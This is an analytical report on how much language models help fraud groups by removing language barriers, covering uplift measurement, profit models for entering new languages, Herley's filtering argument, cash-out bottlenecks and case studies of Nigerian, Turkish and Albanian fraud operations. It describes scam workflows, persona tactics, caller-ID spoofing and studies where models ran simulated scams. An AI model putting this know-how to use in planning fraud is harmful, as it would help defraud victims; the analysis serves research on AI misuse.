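# Measuring how much AI helps fraud by removing language barriers

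## What a language barrier in fraud is, and what uplift means

Fraud is taking money or property by deception, and nearly all of it depends on language. A fraudster has to persuade someone to make a payment, give up a password or read out a code, in a language that person understands and trusts. A group that lacks the language cannot address some people at all, and it loses others who notice the odd phrasing and stop answering. This loss of reach or success is the language barrier. A group's victim pool is the people it can address in a language they will respond to, and it depends more on languages than on borders. For example, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists a warning about criminals who posed as American health insurers and Chinese police to defraud Chinese speakers living in the United States.

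Language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, translate and hold a conversation, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They write many languages fluently, which should have lowered the language barrier in fraud. It is hard to say by how much. Fraud groups already had ways around the barrier, such as hiring people who spoke the language, and public debate tends to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that offenders use AI, that fraud in a given language has risen, and that AI caused the rise.

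### The main kinds of fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. It received just over a million reports in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Its definitions cover most of the frauds relevant to this report.

Phishing is an unsolicited email, text message or call that seems to come from a legitimate company and asks for personal or financial details or passwords. In business email fraud, criminals break into or imitate the email account of someone a firm trusts, often an executive or a supplier, to obtain an unauthorised transfer. Romance fraud exploits a relationship that the victim believes is real. Investment fraud uses false information to sell an investment, usually with a promise of high returns at little risk. Other fraudsters call people and pretend to be officials, such as police officers, which the FBI classifies as government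 impersonation. The FBI separately counts about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, in which criminals may pose as a bank's support staff.

| Kind of fraud | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint | Language it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 | A short written text |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | about $123,000 | A few emails in the right person's style |
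| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,000 | Weeks of chat |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | about $119,000 | Often weeks of chat, plus financial talk |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | about $25,000 | Often live speech, and knowledge of local institutions |

The rows overlap in practice, but the FBI gives each complaint a single type, so a romance scam that leads to a fake investment is counted in only one row. Still, the frequent frauds that need only a short text bring in little per complaint, and much of the money is lost to frauds in which offenders must keep a conversation going. Business email fraud is the exception, because a few sentences can persuade someone to transfer a six-figure sum if they sound like the person the offender is impersonating.

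### One fraud from first message to cash-out

Fraud that combines romance and investment scams requires the widest range of language skills. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of fraud based on interviews with 145 insiders. Most were trafficking survivors who had worked in scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where many workers run online fraud.

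Workers make first contact in bulk. They send "wrong number" texts or start conversations from social media and dating profiles, which they set up with identities that cost $70 to $100 apiece. The opening message is short and reusable, so one good translation can be used on thousands of targets. Handling the replies is harder. Even at this stage, workers must be able to understand what targets write, because within the first few conversations they have to find out the target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience, which the team uses to decide whether to continue.

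Building trust takes weeks or months of daily messages in which the worker keeps up an invented life. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask about its details. The worker has to write informally and stay consistent with earlier messages. Playbooks and ready-made dialogues make this somewhat easier. The persona can also help, since a character who claims to live abroad has an excuse for imperfect grammar. Speech matters little because video calls are rare and workers get through them with face-swapping software or a stand-in.

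Once the target trusts the persona, workers hand over to senior staff, who extract the money. They bring the victim onto a fake trading platform, allow some small real withdrawals, then press for larger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to cash out. To do this, they must improvise as the victim begins to resist. Telephone fraudsters must do the same persuading in live speech and within minutes. They must also know which agency in the country might plausibly call, how people there log in to their bank, and what a police officer would ask. According to *Cyberspace in 2025*, a yearbook from Estonia's information system authority (RIA), callers there pose in turn as a health insurance clerk, a banker and a police officer to get victims' PIN codes.

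Cash-out, the step that moves money from the victim's bank or payment system to the offenders, needs the least language and often the most local presence. Cryptocurrency removes much of the need for local presence. Without it, someone has to open an account or visit the victim. The FBI counted about 725 complaints in 2025 about couriers who collected gold or cash from victims, with losses of $312 million. This limits what fluency alone can do, since a group that writes flawless Finnish gains very little if it has no way to move money out of a Finnish bank.

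Most of the labour comes at the start of this process. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 people, worked on first contact and trust-building, almost all of it in text.

### Translation software, language models and synthetic speech

Before 2022 an offender could already paste a message into a free online translator. Such software translates finished text, typically a sentence or short passage at a time. The user must already know what to say, and gets no advice on whether a Japanese supplier would put it that way. A language model takes an instruction instead. It can draft the message from nothing, read a whole chat history and propose the next reply, or, as *Generative AI Models* (2024) warns, copy a particular executive's writing style. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says the gain is in regional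 context and tone, because traditional translators already delivered perfect spelling and grammar. That claim comes from the security company Proofpoint and probably overstates the quality of the older tools, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. But older translators are the right baseline. If they could already produce a passable phishing email in Spanish, a language model adds only the improvement in quality.

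The two technologies have since merged. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in all 23 language directions of a translation contest. It used language models to draft several versions of each passage, then compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best. *North Small Translate* (2026) treats an older test from 2024, which runs from English into 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the top systems. The 2026 test uses whole documents, which comes closer to what a long fraud requires, since names and forms of address have to stay consistent. Neither test measures whether native speakers would trust a stranger who wrote to them in the translated text.

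Synthetic speech is a separate ability that turns text into a voice, sometimes a clone of a real person's. To conduct a phone call, a system must also understand the victim's speech and answer without a suspicious pause, so a group can have machine fluency (software that passes for a competent speaker) in writing well before it has it on the phone. iTnews, in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, reports an FBI warning that criminals use cloned voices to authorise fraudulent transfers. But delivering a brief instruction in a cloned voice is much easier than holding a twenty-minute conversation with a victim, and in early 2026 RIA still attributed Estonia's scam calls to real people.

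### Uplift and the counterfactual

Uplift is the difference between what offenders achieve with AI and what they would have achieved with the best alternative open to them. In symbols,

uplift = Y(with AI) − Y(best alternative),

where Y is any outcome of interest: clicks, victims, money stolen, or cost per victim (where a fall is the gain). The second term is the counterfactual, what would have happened without AI. It includes hired speakers, bought templates and the older translation software, and nobody observes it directly. The idea has a close relative in "marginal risk", the added risk over existing technology and defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied that standard to a study of AI-written spear phishing (phishing tailored to its recipient) and found no analysis of how the models would get past the protections already built into email services and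 operating systems.

Uplift depends on what the AI is compared with. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to staff at a German university as part of its phishing training. When language models tailored the email to the recipient using public web pages, 10.0% clicked. That was about six percentage points more than the 4.1% who clicked on a generic email written by hand, but about fourteen points less than the 24.2% who clicked when a senior security researcher wrote the emails, with the same information and seven minutes for each. The researcher's sample was only 100 emails, but the gap is wide. The models were much cheaper, at about three cents per email, while the researcher spent nearly twelve hours on those 100 emails, or about half an hour per click.

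The same ten per cent can therefore mean a positive uplift, a negative uplift or a large saving, depending on what the offender would otherwise have done. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that fully automated emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients, against 12% for ordinary scam emails and 54% for emails by human experts. The uplift is 42 percentage points compared with ordinary scam emails and zero compared with expert ones. Neither experiment included a writer who did not know the recipients' language, which is the comparison needed to measure the uplift from removing a language barrier.

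So showing that AI wrote a message does not establish uplift. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports a study in which AI had generated more than 51% of spam. If the senders would otherwise have sent an old template to the same people with the same results, the uplift in money stolen is zero. The FBI's "AI Related" label, which covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million of losses in 2025, does not establish uplift either, because it marks any complaint that mentions AI. Finding that groups using AI earn more is also not enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organisations in general that adopt AI may have been better motivated to begin with, or may have changed something else at the same time.

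Studies measure uplift against different baselines, so a claim of high or low uplift means little until the reader knows which one was used. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who use AI with attackers who use almost none. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) uses a web search as the baseline. In that study, fourteen language models received requests for help with romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft, and 67.5% of the answers were refusals or no better than what experts would expect from a basic search. The paper concludes that the models give relatively little uplift "through information provision". Part of the result reflects safeguards, because models stripped of them produced ready-to-use material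 far more often. More importantly for language barriers, the test measured whether a model can give a criminal new information. It would therefore show no uplift for a fraudster who knows the whole trade but cannot write Portuguese, even though AI might help that person a great deal in practice.

### Three routes from fluency to fraud

Machine fluency could improve messages in languages a group already uses. The measure of this is the success rate, the share of people contacted who reply, click or pay. According to Wang, the attackers in the spam study used AI mainly in this way, removing typos and grammatical errors without changing their strategies. The gain may be small where the text is already competent. In the German experiment, the generic email from a language model had a success rate of 3.7%, against 4.1% for the human one, but the two used different pretexts (a staff survey and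 a password reset), so the comparison is loose.

If fraudsters entered new languages, the spread of victims across languages would change. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember, Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, says that phishing in Japanese was rare for years because attackers lacked the language and the manners, and that language models now supply both. But the spread can also shift for other reasons. The same wave of Japanese phishing relied on a new software kit associated with Chinese-speaking criminals, and a good kit attracts users whether or not they use a language model.

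AI might make labour cheaper by letting a group reach the same people at the same success rate with fewer or less skilled workers. This would show up in cost per conversation, headcount, or the number of chats each worker handles. The alternative to AI can be forced labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paid access to the models, and that this was the main obstacle to full automation.

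Murray and colleagues similarly divide uplift into efficacy (a better chance that an attack succeeds), volume (more attacks) and target (larger and better defended victims). Efficacy uplift corresponds to better messages, and cheaper labour should produce volume uplift. Target uplift fits new languages only loosely, because a new language may just as well give fraudsters access to smaller and poorer victims.

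Whether a language model brings a group new victims or only saves it money depends on the group as much as on the software. Suppose a group writes to 10,000 English speakers, of whom 100 pay, and then uses a language model to write to 10,000 Finnish speakers as well, of whom 50 pay. If the group could never have found a Finnish speaker to hire, the model has brought it 50 more victims. If it had been paying Finnish speakers to get the same 50, the model has only saved it their wages. In the first case, the group has 50% more victims, but its overall success rate has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Someone who tracked only that rate would wrongly conclude that AI had made the group worse at fraud.

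## Economic theory: when it pays to defraud people in another language

A fraud group has reason to take up a new language when the victims it can reach there will bring in more than they cost. In symbols,

profit = N × p × L − W − F,

where N is the number of people the group contacts, p the chance that one of them pays, L the average loss of a person who pays, W the cost of labour and F the fixed cost of acquiring the language. The group should enter if profit is above zero or, when its staff are already busy, above what the same staff would earn in the languages they work in now.

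The fixed cost is what the group must spend before it can defraud anyone in the language. It has to find a speaker it can trust, translate its scripts and fake websites, and learn which stories speakers of the language believe. This cost is about the same whether the group then writes to ten thousand people or ten million. AI reduces the fixed cost most directly, because a language model doesn't have to be recruited and can translate a whole script in minutes. How far the cost falls depends on how easily the group could have managed without AI. If Spanish speakers are easy to hire and Finnish speakers are not, AI saves the group much more on Finnish.

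Labour grows with the number of conversations, since a bulk message costs almost nothing but every reply takes up someone's time. Fluency lowers W when ordinary workers can replace scarce speakers of the language, or when each worker can handle more chats. It may also raise p, if people trust well-written text more. Fluency matters less for N, which depends mostly on how many people speak the language and how many of their phone numbers or addresses the group can get, and for L, which depends mostly on people's savings and which payments their banks let through.

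### A large language and a small one

All the numbers in this example are invented. One per cent of the people contacted reply, and each conversation costs $10.

| | Large language | Small, wealthy language |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that one pays | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Average loss | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Takings | $400,000 | $60,000 |
| Labour | $100,000 | $5,000 |
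| Profit if the language costs $80,000 | $220,000 | −$25,000 |
| Profit if the language costs $20,000 | $280,000 | $35,000 |

The saving is $60,000 in both columns. In the large language, it makes a profitable fraud more profitable, and the same 200 people lose their money. In the small language, it turns a loss into a profit, and ten people who would otherwise not have been contacted become victims. Before the fixed cost, the small language yields $1.10 per person contacted, so the group needs about 73,000 reachable people to cover an $80,000 entry cost, but only about 18,000 to cover a $20,000 one. The small language had too few speakers to be profitable at the higher entry cost. But if the group could always have hired a speaker for $50,000, it would already have been defrauding people in that language, and the language model would only have raised its profit.

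Heiding (2026) applied a similar model to the spear-phishing experiment in which automated emails drew clicks from 54% of recipients. The fixed cost is 260 hours of an engineer's time to build the AI tool, or about $16,120. A successful phish brings in $136, and each email costs a few cents and takes a minute of work. Nobody had credible figures for how often a click leads to money, so the paper borrowed conversion rates from ordinary online marketing. At the highest rate, 7.9%, the tool pays for itself after 2,832 targets. At the median of 2.35% it takes 9,878, and at the lowest, 0.6%, it takes 45,860. The break-even point therefore varies sixteenfold depending on a conversion rate that is close to a guess. All three break-even figures are probably too low, because the model leaves out the work of turning a click into money. However, a group that has built such a tool for English can reuse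 most of it for Finnish, which makes the second language cheaper than the first.

### Why an implausible message can pay

A message that attracts more replies is not always more profitable, because replies cost money to handle. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) cites a catalogue of scam emails in which 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country, although "Nigerian scam" had long been a byword for fraud. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that an obviously absurd story helps the sender. Emails are almost free to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and that work is wasted if the person backs out before paying. An absurd story puts off most readers, so the people who reply are mainly the few who will go on to pay.

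Let G be the net gain from a person who pays, C the cost of corresponding with one who does not, and d the share of people who would pay. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if d × G exceeds (1 − d) × C, which rearranges to

d > C / (G + C).

If one person in a hundred would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only when G is more than 99 times C. When G is lower than that, the fraudster must choose whom to pursue, and any rule that discards most of the non-payers will discard some payers too. In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C and the fraudster can rank a random payer above a random non-payer nine times out of ten. If 10% of people would pay, the fraudster profits most by pursuing 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, the most profitable share falls to 34%, so a tenfold drop in potential victims cuts actual victims about 24-fold.

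This makes small languages harder still. Fraudsters learn whom to pursue from earlier victims. Herley suggests that a very accurate rule for choosing targets might take hundreds of victims, but the small language in the example above supplies only ten. Trial runs are also unreliable. A group that tried its scam on 5,000 people, a tenth of that pool, would have a 37% chance of finding nobody who would pay, and might abandon a profitable language. Machine fluency makes such trials cheap, which could matter even where it doesn't raise the success rate.

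Herley wrote about the story scammers tell and never mentioned spelling, but the popular version of his argument includes it. The University of St Andrews' *The clever reason scammers can't spell* (2019) says that scammers normally make their mistakes on purpose, to isolate the most gullible. If so, fluency could lower profit by attracting replies from sceptics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clumsy message draws 100 replies, of which 10 end in payment, and a fluent one draws 1,000, of which 20 do. Each payment is worth $1,000 and each conversation costs $20. The clumsy message earns $8,000. The fluent one finds twice as many victims but earns nothing, because its conversations cost $20,000, as much as the payments bring in. Fluency raises profit only if more than 2% of the extra repliers pay, and here 10 out of 900 do, or 1.1%.

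This is a weak reason to write badly, though, because a group can tell an absurd story in perfect Finnish and keep the filter. Errors in the opening message also help only a group that can carry on the conversation afterwards, as Herley says the Nigerian scammers can in English. A group that cannot write Finnish gains nothing from filtering Finns, because it cannot answer the ones who reply.

### When follow-up becomes cheap

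If each conversation costs $1 instead of $20, the clumsy message earns $9,900 and the fluent one $19,000. The fluent message earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $11. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made this reply to Herley in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, soon after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that the labour of persuasion, rather than a shortage of replies, limits scams run by people, and that chatbots would supply that labour "in every language under the sun". Herley's formula leads to the same conclusion, because as C approaches zero, so does the threshold, and it makes sense to pursue everyone who answers.

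In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) estimates the cost of the follow-up. Ten language models played the seller in a marketplace scam that offers free furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 simulated conversations, usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation, so one payment in about 4,700 conversations would cover the cost of the models. The payment rate is weak evidence about people, since the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture. A real scammer would also need marketplace and payment accounts, which the test left out. The cost is more informative, because even if a real victim took thirty times as many messages, the conversation would probably cost less than a few minutes of a paid worker's time. Gressel and colleagues report that scam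 syndicates run their own software teams, which explore automation to cut costs.

Scammers still have a reason to screen their victims when conversation is cheap. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between AI agents that run scams and AI agents that pose as victims to learn where the scammers collect their money. A scammer who sends payment details to a decoy may lose the account, and so has to work out which victims are real. In the simulations, scammers abandoned under 1% of conversations when 5% of their apparent victims were decoys, and 78% when 80% were. The scam started to lose money when decoys made up between 55% and 60%. These thresholds depend on costs and payoffs that are largely assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. It would make fluency more valuable to scammers, because screening people by questioning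 them during a conversation takes a better command of the language than screening them with an absurd opening email.

### Where the filtering argument does not fit

Even for mass email, nobody has tested Herley's explanation directly. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had data on the emails people sent but not on what they earned. Beginners may mention Nigeria because they are copying a format that once worked, and Nigerian groups that invite victims to visit may do so because they need accomplices and offices at home. In *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?*, Jakobsson and Yen give reason to doubt that scammers lose nothing when their emails go unanswered. They sent old scam messages to three Gmail accounts. The account that replied automatically received 90% of them in its inbox, while the two that did not reply received about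 2%. Three accounts are very few, but if spam filters treat replies as a sign that a sender is legitimate, a message that nearly everyone ignores will soon reach very few inboxes.

Jakobsson and Yen also believe that credible, targeted scams are replacing the kind that Herley analysed. They asked 107 people to name the main risk in a set of emails. The participants did best on traditional Nigerian scams, but 42% to 63% gave naive answers about messages aimed at a particular recipient, such as someone who had posted an ad on Craigslist.

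The filtering argument fails for targeted fraud. In business email fraud, the offender has already picked the one accountant who can make the transfer, and a mistake that puts the accountant off loses the whole payment. In password phishing, a web page does the follow-up, so C was close to zero long before language models. Live phone calls have no free opening message unless a recording makes the first contact, because the expensive part starts when someone picks up. Scam compounds do filter, but by asking about age, job and investments while using a persona meant to be believed. Herley's argument therefore gives little reason to expect that fluency would make the frauds in which people lose the most money less profitable.

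### Bottlenecks other than language

The entry condition so far assumes that every payment reaches the offender. In the first example, if banks serving speakers of the small language stop half the payments, takings fall to $30,000 and the profit with a language model falls from $35,000 to $5,000. Spending another $10,000 to recruit someone with a local bank account would turn that profit into a $5,000 loss.

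In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that the real limit on fraud with stolen bank passwords in the United States was the difficulty of cashing out. A bank can reverse a transfer between two American accounts once the victim notices it. The offender therefore needs a mule, a person who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that banks cannot recall, often without knowing where it came from. Mules are hard to recruit and last only until the first victim complains. Florêncio and Herley inferred the shortage of mules from the price of stolen logins, which sold for about 5% of the money in the account. That price would make little sense if accounts were easy to empty. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while the four largest American financial firms by assets drew less than 1% of attacks, apparently because savings are hard to move out.

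If that is right, a group steals either what it can trick people out of or what it can cash out, whichever is smaller. When cashing out is the limit, better phishing emails only get the group more passwords it can't use. But the evidence is old and covers only stolen accounts. In investment and romance fraud, victims send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, which moves abroad quickly and which banks cannot reverse. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), about a third of the money Americans lost to scammers in a recent quarter involved cryptocurrency. Cashing out has become easier in these frauds for reasons unrelated to AI, so fluency can now increase losses more than it could in 2010.

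Bank controls differ by country and type of payment. American rules limit a customer's loss to $50 if a thief makes the transfer and the customer reports it within two days. Customers who are talked into paying have much weaker protection. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation that found the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed such victims only 12% of the time in 2023. Banks have less reason to stop payments they don't have to refund.

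Local phone numbers are easier to get. The Record's *European police bust network selling thousands of phone numbers to scammers* (2025) describes a service that sold numbers registered to people in more than 80 countries, from which police seized 40,000 active SIM cards. In *Testimony of Reva Price* (2026), Price told the US Senate that the American system for verifying caller ID was not built for international calls. A language model can only make up a phone number, so a fraudster still has to get a working one elsewhere. In Squire's simulation, one model, Kimi, gave wary buyers an invented number in 16 conversations and was paid in all 16, but those buyers had no way to call it.

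Besides the language barrier, language models ease only one other bottleneck, the lack of local knowledge. The Commission describes a Kenyan man, held in a compound in Myanmar, who posed as a Texas cattle rancher and an Alabama soybean producer. He used ChatGPT to find local idioms and to give credible answers to detailed questions. It is uncertain how much this adds over a web search, because Mai and colleagues found that the models' information was of limited help with fraud. But a worker in the middle of a chat has little time to search.

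### New fraud and fraud that has moved

A fraud group with a fixed number of workers can only start targeting speakers of one language by moving workers away from another. Losses then rise in the new country and fall in the old one, and anyone who looks only at the new country will mistake the move for growth in fraud overall.

Chinese scam groups are the best-documented case. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on telecom fraud from abroad that covered victims inside China and appeared to leave out foreigners. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, groups in Southeast Asia began to turn to foreign victims almost immediately. The Stimson Center's *To Protect Americans, Prioritize Countering Cyber Scam Operations in the Indo-Pacific* also attributes the shift towards English-speaking countries to Chinese crackdowns. Price testified that reported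 online scam losses fell by 30% in China in 2024 and rose by 40% in the United States, but we can't tell how much fraud moved from these percentages without the underlying amounts. Language models did not start the shift, since it began more than a year before ChatGPT. The risk of punishment did change, so the entry condition should count this risk against defrauding people in a given country.

The number of groups able to make the move may still have depended on translation. Some scammers whom China has brought home and released now run small operations from Chinese apartments and target only foreigners, a practice known in Chinese as "foreigner butchering". Chinese official media say they use translation software to feign romance. Police in Jiangxi Province arrested four men who specialised in Japanese victims. If such a group would have closed without the software, all the money it took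 is uplift, even though the crackdown prompted the move and the worldwide total may look no higher. Neither a rise in one country's losses nor a flat world total is therefore enough to show whether there was uplift.

If AI lets each worker handle more conversations, a group could also start defrauding people in a new language without leaving an old one. The Commission finds that scam centres have so far used AI mainly to make their workers more effective, and that trafficking into the compounds has not declined.

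### Predictions

The theory makes several predictions that data could contradict:

1. Since late 2022, losses should have grown fastest, relative to their earlier level, in small and wealthy languages where speakers were hard to hire and machine fluency improved a lot. English should have changed least. If a shared language raises fraud between two countries, that effect should have weakened.
2. Within one language, fraud by text should grow before fraud by live phone call, because software could write well before it could hold a phone conversation. If both rise together, a cause such as leaked customer data or cheaper phone numbers becomes more likely.
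3. As follow-up gets cheaper, the stories in mass advance-fee emails should become more plausible as well as more grammatical, and the average payment should fall as small sums become worth pursuing. Archives of spam could test the first half of this.
4. Where cash-out is the bottleneck, phishing messages and stolen logins should increase faster than stolen money, and mules should be able to demand a larger cut. Losses should follow fluency most closely where payments are instant and hard to reverse.
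5. If staff numbers limit the groups, growth in a newly reached language should coincide with a decline in the languages the same groups worked in before. Growth without such a decline would point to added capacity, from AI or from more workers.

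## Case studies: how fraud groups obtained languages before AI

The cost of working in a new language depends on how a fraud group can get someone who speaks it. Police files, court rulings and a few academic studies show how groups did this before language models. Some offenders had learned the language at school or as migrants. Others hired speakers or held them captive, and groups that needed only a short text could buy or copy one. The cheaper these methods were, and the more languages they covered, the less AI can add.

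### English in Nigerian networks

Nigeria was a British colony until 1960 and English is still its official language, so many Nigerians can write to people in Britain or the United States without help. *The evolution of Nigerian cybercrime* (Lusthaus, Holt and colleagues, 2025) examines how networks of Nigerian offenders have changed over time and how they operate abroad, particularly in Europe. It compares two networks in Britain with 15 American prosecutions from 2017 to 2021. The evidence on each British network comes from police and legal files and an interview with at least one investigator.

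The first network, from the early 2010s, ran a lottery scam. Its members posted professional-looking letters to people in the United States, saying they had won a prize and should contact an agent. The agent asked for a fee of just under $300 and then, by phone and email, for further payments, in some cases until the victim had no money left. About ten managers, at least three of them in London, each had his own list of victims. One kept notes on his victims' children and dogs. A man in Nigeria the others called the "chairman" emailed all of them updates to the story. If a victim asked for the boss, one manager would stand in for another, and girlfriends and their friends supplied female voices.

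This takes a lot of spoken and written English, which the group did not have to buy. But language doesn't explain why several of the managers worked from London, since they could have phoned Americans from Lagos. London had a Nigerian community where they could find people to trust. Almost all the money mules were West African, and some of the managers had probably met in places such as Nigerian restaurants. Lusthaus and colleagues conclude that these offline ties supported the fraud considerably. The diaspora therefore mattered mainly for cash-out and recruitment, and would have mattered for both however the members had learned English.

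The second network, about five years later, committed business email fraud. Its central figure had more than 1.5 million email addresses and sent phishing emails in the name of companies such as DropBox and PayPal. When someone entered a password, he searched that person's mailbox for invoices, changed the bank details on a real one and sent it to whoever was due to pay. His English was poor, and the emails did not match the style of the person he was impersonating. Even so, the investigator believed that about half of these requests worked, though the case files contain no figures to confirm this. If the estimate is roughly right, a real invoice from a familiar sender was usually convincing enough despite the poor English, and better English could at most have doubled his success at this step. Better English might have helped him more at the phishing stage, where very few recipients gave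 up their passwords.

Getting the money out cost him far more than the language did, and a language model would not have reduced that cost. He generally kept 60% of the proceeds and gave 40% to the head of a money-laundering team, who passed about half of that on to his mules.

In at least 10 of the 15 American cases, key offenders lived outside Nigeria, in countries that included the United States, Canada, Ghana, South Africa, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Moving to Malaysia would not give a Nigerian offender a better command of English, so visas, banking or lighter policing are more likely reasons for the move. The English these offenders already spoke let them keep defrauding Americans wherever they lived.

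Côte d'Ivoire, a former French colony in West Africa, would be a useful comparison with Nigeria. Lusthaus and colleagues cite research on fraudsters there who, like Nigerian fraudsters, spend the proceeds on luxury goods and small businesses. If language decides whom a group defrauds, Ivorians should mostly target people in France, and Nigerians should mostly target people in Britain and the United States. But migration ties predict nearly the same targets, because many migrants settle in the country that once ruled theirs. Ivorian frauds against people in Quebec or French-speaking Switzerland would be better evidence that language matters, since neither place ruled Côte d'Ivoire.

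### German speakers in Turkey

For years, fraudsters in Turkey have phoned pensioners in Germany and pretended to be police officers. *BGH zu Fragen der bandenmäßigen Betruges (Falscher Polizeibeamter)* (2022), a note by the German detectives' union BDK on a Federal Court of Justice ruling, describes how one gang worked. Callers in Turkey made 110, the German police emergency number, appear on the victim's phone. They warned of burglars or crooked bank staff and persuaded the victim to hand over cash and valuables for safekeeping. Collectors in Germany, also posing as police officers, picked these up and gave them to "logisticians", who took a share and sent the rest to Turkey.

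Callers posing as German police officers needed excellent German to keep frightened people on the phone, sometimes for a long time, and Germany's federal police said they had it. DW's *'Fake police' stealing from Germany's elderly* (2019) reports that one syndicate took at least €780,000 from 63 pensioners, or about €12,400 each, and that Turkish police arrested 58 suspects in December 2018. BDK's *Bundesweite Tagung „Falsche Polizeibeamte am Telefon“ in Frankfurt am Main* (2017) reports higher losses of €15,000 to €80,000 for most victims, and tens of millions of euros a year in total. Callers also named streets near the victim's home to suggest local knowledge, which they could do with a map and without particular fluency.

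Turkey has many people who grew up speaking German. Kilinç, Mamonova and colleagues (2021), in *New Europe College Yearbook*, cite an estimate that a million migrants returned there from Germany between 1960 and 1990. In every year from 2006 to 2012, more people moved from Germany to Turkey than the other way. The study is based on interviews with 14 men who grew up in Germany, were deported for crimes committed there, and found work in tourism in Antalya. It does not connect them with fraud. Their jobs show that legitimate employers also want fluent German speakers, so a fraud group that needs them has to offer more than a hotel does, in money or in some other way.

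Migration may also have supplied accomplices, which is the main alternative to language as an explanation. A gang that steals cash needs people in Germany to collect it, and someone who has lived there is more likely to know some. The Bundestag's *Organisierte Betrugsstraftaten aus Call-Centern in der Türkei* (2018), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that people from the biker scene were organising some of the calls from Turkey. They may have brought criminal contacts as well as knowledge of German. However, a group can also find collectors without such ties. March-Anzeiger's *«Falscher Polizist» muss in Bern vor Gericht* (2025) reports that Swiss prosecutors accuse a man of working from Turkey to help defraud 14 elderly people in several cantons. He allegedly made some of the calls himself and hired the collectors over social media.

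Weak policing is another possible explanation. In the same answer, the government said that cooperation with Turkish police on this kind of fraud had deteriorated since the 2016 coup attempt. That may help to explain why the call centres survived, but not why they phoned Germans, because a caller in Izmir who was safe from German police would have been about as safe from Danish police. Language probably determined who the victims were here, though we can't tell from these cases how many Danes the same gangs would have defrauded if they had spoken Danish.

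### Call centres with a team for each language

A larger operation can hire speakers of several languages to work in the same call centre. On 17 April 2026, Albanian and Austrian authorities searched three call centres in Tirana and arrested ten people on suspicion of running a fake investment business. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, puts the damage at more than €50 million (Eurojust, 2026). Operators worked in groups of six to eight, divided by language, and called people in the matching national market. The languages included German, English, Italian, Greek and Spanish. Each group had a team leader, and each call centre had a manager above the team leaders.

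The victims had already shown interest before the operators phoned them. According to the European Commission's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network* (2026), they first saw an advertisement on social media or in search results and registered with a fake broker. "Retention agents" then phoned them, posed as investment advisers and managed their accounts over long periods, often with software that gave the agents control of the victim's computer. The Commission says the agents used their familiarity with the language to build trust. Later, operators phoned the same victims again and offered to recover the lost money for an initial deposit of €500.

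Eurojust also reports that operators earned about €800 a month plus a commission that rose with their success. A team of eight cost about €6,400 a month before commission, or about €77,000 a year. Even if each of the 443 computers that police seized had its own operator, basic pay would have come to only about €4.3 million a year.

But the €800 wage paid for persuasion as well as German, and the group would have had to pay for persuasion in any language. The German alone cost the difference between this wage and what an equally persuasive person without German would have earned. Eurojust gives a single figure for all operators. If the teams earned the same, none of the five languages was especially scarce in Tirana. However, commission could have made their pay differ, since a team that called richer countries would earn more from the same percentage.

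Language explains how the group divided its staff and which country each team called. Low wages better explain why the call centres were in Tirana and not in Vienna, where many of the known victims lived. Distance from the victims' police may also have helped the group, since almost three years passed between the first cluster of reports in Vienna and the raids. All the teams had the same employer, city and police, so none of these can explain why there was a Greek team and apparently no Finnish one. The theory of fixed costs would predict that gap, because Greek is the language of a neighbouring country where many Albanians have worked, while Finnish speakers would be very hard to find in Tirana. This case supports the prediction only weakly, because Eurojust's list may be incomplete.

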